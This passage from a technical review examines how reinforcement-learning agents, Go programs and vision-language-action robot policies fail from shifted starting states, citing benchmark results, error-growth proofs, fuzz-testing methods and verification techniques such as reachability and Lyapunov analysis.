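| --- | --- | --- |
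| Humanoid, PPO | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Humanoid, SAC | 0.9% | 38.0% |
| Two-legged walker, PPO | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Two-legged walker, SAC | 0.8% | 26.9% |
| Four-legged robot, PPO | 1.0% | 3.5% |
| Four-legged robot, SAC | 0.6% | 2.7% |

These shifts were large. Each humanoid held its upper body in its own fixed posture, and the states of different agents hardly overlapped. An agent that took over had to move from the other's posture to its own without losing its balance, which was much easier on four legs. The results show how narrow the range of familiar states can be, but they do not cover very small shifts, such as a millimetre.

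The study also included agents trained to withstand false sensor readings. On the humanoid, they failed less often than ordinary PPO agents after most takeovers, but on the walker they failed slightly more often. Training an agent to withstand false readings therefore doesn't reliably help it handle a real change of state.

The SAC agents' value estimates partly predicted whether they would fail. When a humanoid took over from another SAC agent, its estimate averaged 103 in states where it went on to fall and 305 where it kept going, compared with 590 in its own states. The successful agents did almost as well as the ones they replaced, so the low estimate of 305 mostly reflected unfamiliarity. In Amidar, the estimates were too high. This is consistent with the humanoid results, because an estimate can fall in an unfamiliar state and still be far above the reward the agent will get.

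### What counts as small when states are discrete?

Unlike a robot's position, a board position cannot change by an arbitrarily small amount. If we measure distance by the number of elements that differ, the smallest possible change is one. Every policy is then continuous, because two positions less than one apart are identical. The Lipschitz constant is still meaningful as the largest effect of changing a single element, but even a good policy may have a large one. In Go, where two players place stones on a grid to surround territory, one stone can decide whether a large group survives, so a good player should respond very differently depending on whether that stone is there.

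Counting pixels has the same weakness, because two states can look the same on the grid and still require different moves. *Where It Breaks* (2026) examined a Pac-Man agent that uses a vision-language model, a network that processes both images and text. In 431 recorded states, the agent had the correct grid positions but often lacked a ghost's direction of travel. A check on its planned moves rejected every option in 292 of these states. Correcting the positions by fractions of a grid cell left the number at 292, but supplying the ghosts' directions reduced it to 92.

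A useful definition therefore has to limit both the size of a change and its consequences. *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) does this for Go by adding one or two stones to a position and keeping the same player to move. Each stone must be "meaningless", meaning that placing it is worth no more than passing. In practice, the estimated chance of winning may change by at most 10 percentage points. The stones must also be in areas that one player already controls.

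Because the programs play better than people, Lan and colleagues used a strong program, KataGo, as the judge, running 800 simulations per move. A simulation is one step of a search that explores possible continuations, guided by a neural network. They also gave KataGo the best move from the original position as a hint, in case the added stones misled it too.

### Extra stones in Go

The team looked for positions where a program chose a good move before the stones were added and a losing one afterwards. One set of tests used 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. The table shows the share of games in which the team found at least one altered position that made KataGo blunder. With one simulation, KataGo plays the move its network prefers.

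| KataGo's simulations per move | One added stone | One or two added stones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 84% | 100% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% |

In one example, KataGo was playing Black and could capture a large group of white stones. After two irrelevant stones were added elsewhere, it saved four of its own stones instead, which gained much less.

Three amateur players checked a random sample of 100 cases. They quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of the cases. They recognised all the bad moves that networks made without search, but only 70% of those made with search, because the remaining errors were subtler.

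These percentages don't measure how often a random extra stone causes a blunder, because a game counted if even one altered position led to a failure. Each game had about 600,000 possible altered positions on average, and KataGo with 50 simulations evaluated about 90,000 per game, so blunders could be very rare and still turn up in most games. More search also helps, and KataGo was tested with at most 50 simulations per move.

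Part of the sensitivity comes from the network's input, which includes the order of recent moves. Lan and colleagues noticed that the programs relied too heavily on the last move. An added stone takes the place of the opponent's real last move and draws the network's attention away from it. When they averaged the network's preferences over two orderings of the same moves, failures with one added stone fell from 84% to 58% of games, and failures with up to two fell from 100% to 89%. Both orderings gave the same board, so some of the apparent sensitivity to the position was due to the move history.

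### Learning from more varied states

In Amidar, the most effective remedy was to start every training episode with 50 random actions. Witty and colleagues found that an agent trained this way scored almost twice as much as the standard agent from human starts and from all five kinds of unreachable start, and it also did better in the normal game. Longer training did not help in the same way, since copies saved before training had finished scored less in the normal game but handled altered starts slightly better.

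The random actions could never produce an unreachable state, so the agent must have learned something that carried over to such states. Weltevrede and colleagues found the same effect in a small grid world with four rooms. They trained DQN agents from 40 starts and varied how long the agents kept exploring. The agents stored all their experience and kept learning from it. More exploration hardly affected returns from the training starts, but it increased the share of reachable states where the policy was optimal. It also improved returns from 40 new reachable starts and from 40 unreachable ones where the doorways had moved. Weltevrede and colleagues attribute the improvement from unreachable starts to better internal representations.

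For the robots, Lan and colleagues started some training runs from states the agent had visited earlier. They chose each state from a few promising candidates, picking the one with the lowest estimated value because it was likely to be the least familiar. When humanoids trained with SAC took over from other SAC agents, the failure rate fell from 38.0% to 5.8%, and performance from normal starts did not drop.

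Adding a few extra starting states can increase failures, however. In another version, the humanoid practised from the states of other trained agents. Failures fell to 13.2% with 16 such agents but rose to 55.7% with only one, perhaps because the humanoid overfitted to that agent's runs.

Practice on one kind of position did not protect KataGo against attacks that used other kinds. After researchers discovered that the program mishandled certain circular groups of stones, its developers started a small share of its practice games from hand-written positions of this kind, at first 0.08% and later a few tenths of a percent. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained opponents still beat the resulting networks. One of them won 91% of its games against the strongest network from the end of 2023, using a trick that didn't involve circular groups. These opponents steer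 whole games towards a weakness, so they are a much harder test than a random change to the starting position.

### Recent tests

More recent studies have altered Atari games by editing the console's memory. *HackAtari* (2024) introduced a collection of such variants and found that the scores of PPO agents dropped in slightly unfamiliar situations. Agents trained on the variants mastered them, much like the separately trained agents in Amidar.

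In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) used an expanded version to test agents on changes that should make a game easier or leave it equally hard. For example, they stopped all the cars in Freeway and moved the player's shields one or three pixels to the right in Space Invaders. Every type of agent did significantly worse on average across the variants of 17 games. The agents had trained with sticky actions, so practice with unreliable controls was not enough to prepare them for a changed game.

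The team also asked 128 people to play 15 of the games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original game and one variant. People adapted far better than the agents, so the agents' losses are unlikely to be due to the variants being harder.

One possible reason for these losses is that agents rely on shortcuts, as some do in Pong. The computer opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so an agent can estimate the ball's height from the height of that paddle. Agents that relied on this shortcut played worse when the opponent stopped following the ball. An agent can therefore be unaffected by many large changes and still fail after a small one that breaks its shortcut.

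The average drop combines the effects of very different changes, most of which last the whole game. The shifted shields come closest to a slightly altered start, but are only one variant among about 30. The drop also varied between agents. IMPALA, which uses a larger network than most of the others, still scored above human level on average in the altered games. Agents that work with a list of objects instead of raw pixels lost the least, about 20%. Most of the training methods date from 2015 to 2018, so the study doesn't show how the newest game-playing systems would do.

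Varied starts can also distort test results. The Pac-Man agent in *Where It Breaks* practised from saved positions in difficult parts of the game. The paper warns that success from such positions can be a poor measure of how well an agent plays a full game, because the agent may never reach them from the normal start. *Where It Breaks* therefore recommends testing from the normal start as well.

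## How do camera-driven robot policies cope with shifted starting positions?

Robot arms that work from camera images usually succeed when an object starts a few centimetres from its usual place, but many fail when it starts 20 centimetres away. Most of the recent evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and output arm movements.

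*What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenVLA, a camera-driven robot policy, works. Two image networks convert the camera image into lists of numbers, and a language model with 7 billion parameters processes these together with the instruction. The language model then outputs the next movement as it would output words, choosing one of 256 values for each component, such as how far to move the gripper forward. Another family of policies, π0 and its successor π0.5, produces continuous movements by gradually turning random noise into a short sequence of actions.

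Developers first train most vision-language-action models (VLAs) by imitation. The model learns to output the action that a person or a planning program took in each recorded situation, without receiving rewards or practising the task. Some developers then tune the model with reinforcement learning. When a VLA fails from a shifted start, the cause may therefore be a weakness of imitation, in which case the failure is weak evidence about reinforcement learning.

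### Moving the object

The usual test for VLAs is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for an arm at a table, with 50 demonstrations of each task. Many models succeed in over 90% of attempts. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks differ from the training tasks only in shifts of the objects' positions that are too small to notice by eye. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model copes with tiny shifts, but no evidence about larger ones.

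A harder benchmark changes the objects, their positions, the instruction, the task or the surroundings. In its main position test, where objects trade places, OpenVLA and π0 scored 0% in all four groups of tasks, and π0.5 scored between 8% and 38%.

A separate test moves only the object the arm must pick up. Zhou and colleagues plot the results against distance in units they don't define, but Singh and Kanjilal (2026), in *RageVLA*, worked out from the benchmark's files that 0.1 units is 7 cm. By that conversion, OpenVLA and π0 failed almost completely beyond 14 cm. Singh and Kanjilal also tested π0.5 and their own model, RageVLA, with up to 200 attempts at each distance. The table leaves out attempts that no policy could complete, for example because the object was out of reach.

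| Shift of the object | π0.5, along x | π0.5, along y | RageVLA, along x | RageVLA, along y |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 cm | 91% | 92% | 98% | 99.5% |
| 14 cm | 60% | 61% | 88% | 94% |
| 21 cm | 40% | 19% | 91% | 84% |
| 28 cm | 11% | 8% | 87% | 55% |
| 35 cm | 0% | 0% | 83% | 52% |

When the starting position was not shifted, π0.5 succeeded in all 200 attempts, so its true failure rate is probably below 1.5% in that case. Its average success rate over ten tasks falls gradually as the starting position shifts farther, but this could also happen if each task had a sharp limit at a different distance.

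Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures to memorised movements. When they removed the object, the arm still reached for the place where the object usually stood. Such a policy fails because its actions barely depend on the object's position, which means its Lipschitz constant with respect to that position is close to zero. How far the object can move before the grasp fails then depends on the gripper. If the jaws open to 8 cm and the object is 6 cm wide, the arm can be off by only 1 cm either way. π0.5 must adjust its movements to some extent, since it still succeeded in over 90% of attempts after a shift of 7 cm.

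RageVLA differs from π0.5 in two ways. Singh and Kanjilal trained it on about 130,000 generated demonstrations, nearly all with the objects and furniture in new places, and a separate network gives it a list of the objects' positions. When they shuffled the positions in this list without changing the camera images, success in the original layout fell from 96.5% to 21.5%, so the policy uses these positions. They did not test the varied demonstrations and the list separately, so we don't know how much each contributes.

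### Moving the arm or the camera

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) also shifted the arm's starting pose and the camera in *LIBERO-Plus*. They changed the arm's joint angles by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians (6 to 29 degrees). Turning a joint half a metre from the gripper by that much moves the gripper 5 to 25 cm, so even the smallest shift is far from tiny. They moved the camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene by 15 to 75 degrees, or turned it by 2 to 10 degrees.

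| Model | No shift | Arm's pose | Object layout | Camera |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 4.1% | 31.6% | 1.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 59.7% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 15.8% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 4.3% |

OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA that outputs continuous movements and uses a second camera on the robot's wrist. The layout column combines two changes, adding distracting objects and moving the target. For several models, moving the target caused most of the drop in performance.

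These results don't show how success depends on the size of the shift. Fei and colleagues assigned each task in the benchmark to one of five difficulty levels by counting how many of four reference models completed it, so success falls from level to level by construction.

Moving the camera is closer to a false sensor reading than to a shifted start, because the arm and objects stay where they were and the right movement is unchanged. The two kinds of shift can call for different remedies. A version of OpenVLA-OFT without the wrist camera did much worse than the version with it when the main camera moved (16.8% success), but slightly better when the arm started in a new pose (43.7%). Fei and colleagues then trained a model on over 20,000 extra demonstrations with varied cameras, lighting and other conditions, but no new arm poses. On the final benchmark, success rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with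 shifted cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with shifted arms.

Newer models do better overall. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives π0.5 an average of 84.6% across all the LIBERO-Plus changes, compared with 71.4% for OpenVLA-OFT. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 87.8% for a model that learns to predict how the scene will change as well as how to act. The model succeeded in 98.2% of attempts without any shift and 96.2% from shifted arm poses, but only 60.9% with a shifted camera. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that another recent model, ABot-M0, scored only 60.8% from shifted arm poses, compared with 80.0% on LIBERO-Plus as a whole and 96.8% on the original LIBERO tasks.

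### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Liu and colleagues compared the two ways of tuning OpenVLA on a single simulated task, putting an object on a plate with a robot arm. One version was trained to imitate 16,000 runs by a planning program, by which point adding more demonstrations no longer helped. The other was first trained on 140 demonstrations and then with PPO, with a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for placing it. In both cases, training varied the table, the object and the positions of the object and plate, but the arm always started in the same pose.

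| Test | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Conditions as in training | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| Object and plate outside the training area | 56.8% | 80.7% |
| New starting pose of the arm | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object jumps to a new place during the run | 28.6% | 74.5% |
| New table | 71.9% | 84.4% |

When the robot arm started in a new pose, the policy trained by imitation kept 43% of its normal success rate, while the one trained by reinforcement learning kept 85%. With a new table, both kept about 90%, so reinforcement learning did not make the policy more robust to a change in appearance alone.

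Practice probably helps because a policy that makes mistakes reaches states that the demonstrations never include. During training, the practising policy covered more of the workspace, with more varied gripper angles, and learned to try again after a failed grasp. The imitating policy carried on as if the grasp had worked. The planning program rarely makes such mistakes, so its runs contain few examples of recovery. Human demonstrations might contain more. Liu and colleagues tested only this task, in simulation.

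Tuning with reinforcement learning doesn't always help with shifted starts. Fei and colleagues also tested RIPT-VLA, which is OpenVLA-OFT further trained with reinforcement learning. It scored 36.7% from shifted arm poses, compared with 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT, and its scores for shifted layouts and cameras were no better. One likely reason is that OpenVLA-OFT already succeeds in 97% of normal attempts, so practice from familiar starts provides few mistakes to learn from. RIPT-VLA's training method tries each start several times and discards those where every attempt has the same outcome. If it made eight attempts per start, each with a 97% chance of success, it would discard 78% of the starts.

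*Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trade-off between PPO's robustness and the much greater resources needed to train while the robot acts. *Many Ways to Succeed* (2026) suggests that the variety of successful behaviour a policy explores during tuning also matters.

### How copying errors grow

A policy trained by imitation copies the expert imperfectly. Each error takes it slightly off the demonstrated path, where its next action may be worse. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that such errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system that looks easy to control.

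They assume that the system is smooth, deterministic and stable. Stable means that differences between trajectories shrink exponentially, both when the expert is in control and when nobody is. They assume that the expert's policy is also smooth and deterministic, and that the learner has only the demonstrations and doesn't know how the system responds to actions. They also assume that the learned policy has no memory, that its average action changes smoothly with the state, and that any randomness in its actions is the same in every state.

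Under these assumptions, Simchowitz and colleagues construct tasks in which a learner can match the demonstrations to within an error of about ε, but running its policy for H steps produces an error of at least a constant times 1.05ᴴ × ε, up to a ceiling. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130.

The proof relies on two systems that look the same in the demonstrations. The state consists of two numbers, x and y, and the actions are u and v. With one choice of the proof's parameter, the first system is

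x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + 0.3y(t) + u(t)

y(t+1) = −0.3x(t) + 0.6y(t) + v(t)

and the second is

x(t+1) = −0.95x(t) + 0.3y(t) + u(t)

y(t+1) = 0.6y(t) + v(t)

Both systems are stable without any control. In the first, a positive x makes y negative, which pulls x back toward zero. Near zero, however, all the demonstrations have x = 0, and the expert's action there is u = −0.3y, which cancels the effect of y on x. A learner that copies this action removes the feedback that kept the first system stable.

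The learner therefore needs a correction of its own, u = ax, but the demonstrations contain no information about a. Each step multiplies an error in x by 1.2 + a in the first system and by −0.95 + a in the second. The error shrinks in the first system only if a is below −0.2, and in the second only if a is above −0.05, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.125, still lets errors grow by 7.5% a step in both systems.

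A learner that made no errors would stay at x = 0. To rule this out, Simchowitz and colleagues add a region further away where the expert follows a complicated function that the learner can only approximate, so the learner arrives near zero with a small error in x. A small shift of the starting state in the x direction would grow in the same way as this error.

For systems that may be unstable without control, there is a proof that no method of learning from demonstrations alone can rule out exponential growth in error if the state has enough dimensions. The corresponding construction for stable systems no longer works if the policy has memory, has outputs that can jump, or adds noise that depends on the state. Many vision-language-action models have at least one of these properties. π0 generates its actions from noise, and many models use action chunking, carrying out several actions before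 using a new camera image.

In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove that long enough action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable without control. During a chunk, the system's own stability shrinks the error, and the policy can't interfere by making a wrong correction. They note that many robot arms meet this condition because a fast low-level controller steers the gripper to whatever position the policy commands. For systems that are unstable without control, they prove that adding noise to the expert's actions while recording prevents exponential error growth, since the demonstrations then include corrections. Simchowitz and colleagues similarly prove that ordinary imitation avoids exponential error growth when the demonstrations are sufficiently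 spread out.

The exponential bound is a worst case, so it shows that hard tasks exist but not that picking up a bowl is one of them. The failures in LIBERO-PRO also look different, because an arm that reaches for the object's old position makes a large error from the start.

### Finding a hole by touch

A robot can make up for a wrong position estimate if it can feel its surroundings. Brown, Hollinger and Lee (2026), in *Learning Hybrid-Control Policies for High-Precision In-Contact Manipulation Under Uncertainty*, used PPO to train simulated arms to insert a fragile peg into an 8 mm hole with about 0.5 mm of clearance. The policies received estimates of positions, speeds and forces instead of images. Some could only command positions, while hybrid policies could choose in each direction whether to command a position or a force.

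The gripper started about 5 cm above the hole, with random offsets of typically 2 cm sideways and 1 cm vertically, and the estimate of the hole's position was typically off by 1 mm. The position-only policies succeeded in 95.4% of attempts and the hybrid ones in 97.0%, so centimetres of variation in the start did little harm. Errors of up to 7.5 mm in the estimate did much more harm, with the hybrid policies succeeding in nearly 40% of simulated attempts and the position-only ones in about 30%. On a real arm, the best of five trained hybrid policies succeeded in 68% of attempts, and the best of five position-only policies in 33%.

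If the position error along each horizontal axis is equally likely to be anything up to 7.5 mm, a robot that relies only on its position estimate comes within 0.5 mm of the hole less than 1% of the time. Nearly every success therefore requires a search. The hybrid policies learned to press the peg against the surface with a firm, steady force and slide it until it dropped in, so they could reach the hole from many starting errors. The position-only policies repeatedly lost contact and hit the surface again.

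Brown and colleagues also trained policies that command positions but can vary how stiffly the arm holds them. These succeeded about as often as the hybrid policies, which control force directly, but on the real arm the hybrid policy pressed with up to 30% less force on average.

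## How can rare bad starting states be found or ruled out?

A robot that succeeds in 100 trials out of 100 may still fail from some starting states. If a policy fails from 0.05% of its starting states, the chance that 100 random trials miss all of them is 0.9995¹⁰⁰, or about 95%. The average score is also a poor indicator of these failures. If a success earns about 1,000 points and a failure earns none, the failures lower the expected score by only half a point. If successful runs typically vary by 20 points, chance alone shifts an average over 100 trials by about 2 points.

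### What clean trials prove

A policy with failure rate p succeeds in all of n random trials with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% gives the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate when no trial fails, which is roughly 3/n. So 100 trials without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Showing that it is below 0.05% takes about 6,000 trials without a failure. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) describes the general version of this bound, which also covers runs with failures. A single failure in 100 trials raises the limit from about 3% to 4.7%.

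*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a self-driving car for which one accident outweighs 100 million miles of faultless driving. By the 3/n rule, its maker would need about 300 million miles without an accident to be 95% confident that the car is worth deploying.

The bound applies only to the distribution the trials came from. Trials spread over a whole room give little evidence about starts within a millimetre of one position, so a tester who cares about tiny shifts has to sample starts from within that distance.

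Rare failures can span a wide range of each starting value. A square region containing 0.05% of the starts spans 2.2% of each value's range when there are two starting values, but a cube-shaped region with the same share spans 85% of each range when there are 47. A tester who varied one joint at a time might never notice such a region, because failure depends on the combination of values.

In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) ran four trained agents from 100,000 random starts each, and each agent failed between 56 and 226 times. These rates aren't typical of trained agents, because Lin and colleagues retrained until each agent had at least one failure but fewer than 500. Still, the results show that small changes in the starting state can cause a failure. One agent controlled a simulated humanoid whose 47 starting positions and velocities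 each differed from a standing pose by at most 0.01, and the humanoid fell within 1,000 steps from 0.11% of the starts.

In *DreamTest*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a similar test of a humanoid trained with another method, allowing starting-state differences of up to 0.03. The humanoid fell within 300 steps from about 7% of its starts. The wider range may not explain the whole increase, because the agents also differed.

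On three simpler tasks, Lin and colleagues plotted which starting states led to failure. Many of these states formed solid blocks, typically where the task was hardest, but others were isolated points surrounded by successful starts. A small shift from one of those successful starts can lead to failure.

### Learning from weaker agents

An agent that rarely fails provides few examples of what a bad start looks like. Uesato and colleagues' solution was to learn from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often:

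1. During training, record each starting state, whether the run failed, and how far training had progressed.
2. Train a second network to predict the probability of failure from these records.
3. Draw 1,000 or 10,000 random starts and let this network pick the one most likely to fail.
4. Run the final agent from that start. If it succeeds, draw a new batch.

The third step takes little computation, because evaluating a network requires far less than simulating a run. The method relies on the final agent failing in similar ways to earlier agents.

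Uesato and colleagues tested the method on a simulated racing car and a humanoid, training five agents for each task. For the car, each starting state was a different track, and a failure was a collision with a wall. The humanoid had to stay standing from a wide range of starting poses.

| Median number of runs to find a failure | Random starts | Chosen starts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Racing car | 1,000 | 5 |
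| Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 |

Training the humanoid took fewer than 300,000 runs. A tester using random starts would need more runs than that for a 95% chance of seeing one failure. Retrying the starts that had caused failures in training took a median of 10,000 runs to find one. For one agent this method found none, because an agent can learn to handle those starts and still fail from others.

A deliberate search exaggerates how common failures are, but importance sampling can correct for this. Suppose risky starts make up 1% of the normal distribution but half of the test runs. Each failure from a risky start then counts as 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, of a failure. If 10 of 1,000 runs fail, all from risky starts, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.02%. With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 runs to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three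 with 95% confidence, while random testing needed 510,000.

They also compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training. The failure rate did not fall steadily, so the last version could not be assumed to be the best. After 500,000 random runs in total, 36 of the versions had never failed, so random testing couldn't show which of them was best. The version chosen by the directed search failed less than a third as often as the one chosen by random testing.

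### Modifying starts that look promising

Fuzz testing finds software bugs by running a program on many slightly modified inputs. *MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) adapts it to agents by modifying only the starting state. It first runs the agent from a pool of random starts. It then reruns the agent from each start with a small shift and divides the change in return by the size of the shift. This ratio estimates how sharply the return changes near that start in the direction of the shift. MDPFuzz picks starts with larger ratios more often, modifies them and runs the agent again. It adds a modified start to the pool if the return fell or if the run passed through unfamiliar states.

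In 12 hours, the program found an average of 162 crashes from 3,477 modified starts for a car in the CARLA driving simulator, and 124 from 6,602 for a two-legged walker. A network that steers aircraft away from collisions crashed less often, with 136 crashes from about 162,000 modified starts. Most of these changes were not tiny. In CARLA, the program moved and turned all 100 vehicles, and for the walker it rearranged the ground.

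Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. For example, in one game the code stored the final state of each run in the pool instead of the starting state. They rewrote the method and compared it with random testing and with a simpler version that ignored whether a run was unfamiliar. Both versions beat random testing on six of seven tasks. The exception was Lunar Lander, where the agent failed from only about 0.5% of starts. The simpler version found at least as many failures as the full one on every task, and 175% more on the aircraft task, so the search for unfamiliar runs seems unnecessary.

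Lin and colleagues found that fuzzing can be worse than random testing when failures are rare. They compared both with their own method, which spreads its tests evenly but begins with the starting states a person would expect to be hardest, such as a pole that is already leaning and moving. The table gives the average number of tests each method needed to find the first failure.

| | Cart Pole | Lunar Lander | Mountain Car | Humanoid |
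| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failures in 100,000 random starts | 226 | 164 | 56 | 112 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| Hardest starts first | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |

MDPFuzz searches for starting states with lower returns. In Cart Pole, every successful run earns exactly 500 points, so the returns can't guide the search towards a failure. In Mountain Car, starts near the failing ones also have low returns, which guide the search to the failures. MDPFuzz also began with 2,000 random starts from which the agent had succeeded, and the counts appear to leave these out. In Mountain Car, 2,000 random starts would include a failure about two-thirds of the time, so the advantage over random testing is much smaller than it looks.

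Hard starting states are not always easy to predict. Lin and colleagues guessed that the car would struggle most when it started at rest near the bottom of the valley, but it failed when it started some way up one side.

Different fuzzing methods may still find similar weaknesses. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) compares five fuzzing methods on three tasks. Safety monitors based on the crashes one method found also worked well on crashes that other methods found.

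### Predicting the whole run

Uesato and colleagues' network predicts the probability of failure directly from the starting state. Xu and colleagues instead train a model on the agent's training log to predict, step by step, what the agent will observe, what it will do and whether the run will end. For each new start, the model generates several possible runs and averages their predicted chances of failure. The tester then runs the real agent only from the starts with the highest averages.

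With 50 real runs, this method found an average of 21.5 new failures for the humanoid, while methods without a learned predictor found at most 4. The best earlier predictor found 17.6, and the difference could be due to chance. On a parking task, the new method found 14.5 failures, compared with 11.2 for the best earlier predictor and 0.5 for random testing.

A failure counted as new if its starting values, rounded to four decimal places, were not identical to those of any known failure. The parking search began from known failures, so some of the failures it found may be near-copies of them. The best humanoid search ranked 3,000 new random starts, which makes near-copies unlikely.

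Xu and colleagues also reran 10,658 of the humanoid's logged starts with the final agent. The overall failure rate barely changed, from 7.0% to 6.6%, but the agent now succeeded from 439 of the starts that had failed, more than half of them, and failed from 406 that had succeeded. Some of these changes may be due to randomness, since each start was run only once with the final agent. Still, a list of bad starts may be valid for only one version of an agent, so a tester should repeat the search after further training.

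The 3/n bound doesn't apply when a directed search finds no failures, because the starting states it tries are not a random sample. Uesato and colleagues suggest running random tests alongside the search, which at most doubles the amount of testing.

### False readings chosen to do harm

Other researchers look for harmful sensor readings rather than harmful starting states. In 2017, Huang and colleagues showed that altering the screen image too slightly for a person to notice could make trained Atari agents play much worse. Their attack used the gradients of the agent's network to decide whether to brighten or darken each pixel.

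Such an attack works because many tiny effects can add up. Suppose an image has 84 × 84 pixels and the network's preference for an action is a weighted sum of the pixels, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.004 in the most harmful direction shifts the preference by 0.28. Changing each one by the same amount, up or down at random, typically shifts it by only 0.003. Starting a robot a millimetre to the left also changes many pixels, but the scene determines those changes, and they are unlikely to match the most harmful pattern.

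In 2020, Zhang and colleagues formalised such attacks as a state-adversarial decision process. At each step, an adversary sees the true state s and picks a reading from a permitted set B(s), such as all readings within 0.01 of s.

If the agent's policy is fixed, finding the worst adversary is a reinforcement learning problem. The adversary's action is the false reading it gives the agent, and its reward is the negative of the agent's. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) trains adversaries this way. An attack based only on the network's gradients considers one action at a time, but a trained adversary can plan ahead. For example, it can induce an action that looks harmless now but makes a crash unavoidable later.

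These results apply to a shifted start only for the first action. If no reading within 0.01 of the true state can change that action by more than 0.05, then a real shift of 0.01 can't either. A policy that ignores its sensors is unaffected by false readings but can't correct a real shift. In the relay-race experiment with simulated robots, this may help explain why agents trained to withstand false readings failed slightly more often than ordinary ones after taking over a two-legged walker.

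A successful attack also doesn't show that a shifted start is dangerous, because the adversary can interfere at every step, whereas the start shifts only once. Pang and colleagues forced a simulated car to steer fully left or right in one of every 100 frames, and none of 1,000 runs ended in a collision. When they forced the steering in half of the frames, only 11.5% of runs ended in one. An abrupt change in one action is therefore weak evidence of a coming failure, at least in ordinary driving.

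### Proofs about a single action

Tests can find bad starting states, but only a proof can rule them out. The easiest proofs limit how a small change in the state can affect a single action. A local Lipschitz constant bounds how much a motor command can change, and the action-gap radius gives a distance within which the policy's choice from a list of actions stays the same. A tighter method takes a whole box of inputs and calculates the lowest and highest values that each layer of the network can produce.

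Such proofs can handle networks with image inputs because the computation grows with the size of the network, not with the number of possible images. Their bounds can be loose in deep networks, and each proof covers only one action.

### Proofs about a set of starts

Reachability analysis checks every start in a region at once. It calculates a set that contains all the possible next states, then repeats the calculation on each new set. If none of the sets touches a forbidden region, every start is safe for the number of steps covered. The method needs equations for the environment as well as the policy.

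The calculated sets have to be larger than the true ones to keep the calculation manageable, and the excess can grow. Take the system x(t+1) = 1.2x(t) + u(t) with the firm policy u = −0.5x and starting states between 0.5 and 0.6. The true next states lie between 0.35 and 0.42. A simple method calculates separate ranges for 1.2x (0.60 to 0.72) and u (−0.30 to −0.25), then adds them to get 0.30 to 0.47. This range is too wide because the method pairs the largest x with the weakest correction, which the policy never does. After ten steps, the calculated range is about 20 wide, while the true one is 0.003 wide.

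Better methods keep track of how the action depends on the state, or split the starting region into smaller boxes. Splitting can take a lot of computation, because ten pieces per dimension make 10¹² boxes for a drone with 12 state variables and 10⁴⁷ for the humanoid. Methods that store a value at every point of a grid become impractical with fewer dimensions, since 100 points per dimension already require a trillion values in six dimensions. Published proofs for neural-network controllers have mostly covered systems with a dozen state variables or fewer, over short periods.

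Contact with the ground also makes the analysis harder, because a walker may land on its left foot first from some starts in the region and on its right from others, and the analysis has to follow both cases. In a chaotic loop, even a perfect calculation doesn't keep the set small, because the trajectories in it move apart.

### Proofs about where the system ends up

A Lyapunov function can give a guarantee over an unlimited number of steps. It assigns each state a number V that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, like the height of a ball above the bottom of a bowl. Suppose V falls at every step from every state in the region where V is below some level c, except the target itself. If the dynamics and the policy are continuous, every trajectory that starts in this region stays there and approaches the target. The region is therefore part of the target's region of attraction,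 the set of all starting states that eventually lead to the target.

For example, suppose the firm policy's motor can push with a force of at most 1. When |x| is at most 2, the next state is 0.7x, as before. Beyond that, the motor is at its limit, and the next state's distance from zero is 1.2|x| − 1, which is smaller than |x| only if |x| is below 5. With V = x², V therefore falls at every step from every nonzero start between −5 and 5, so all of these starts lead to zero, while a start at 5.01 drifts away.

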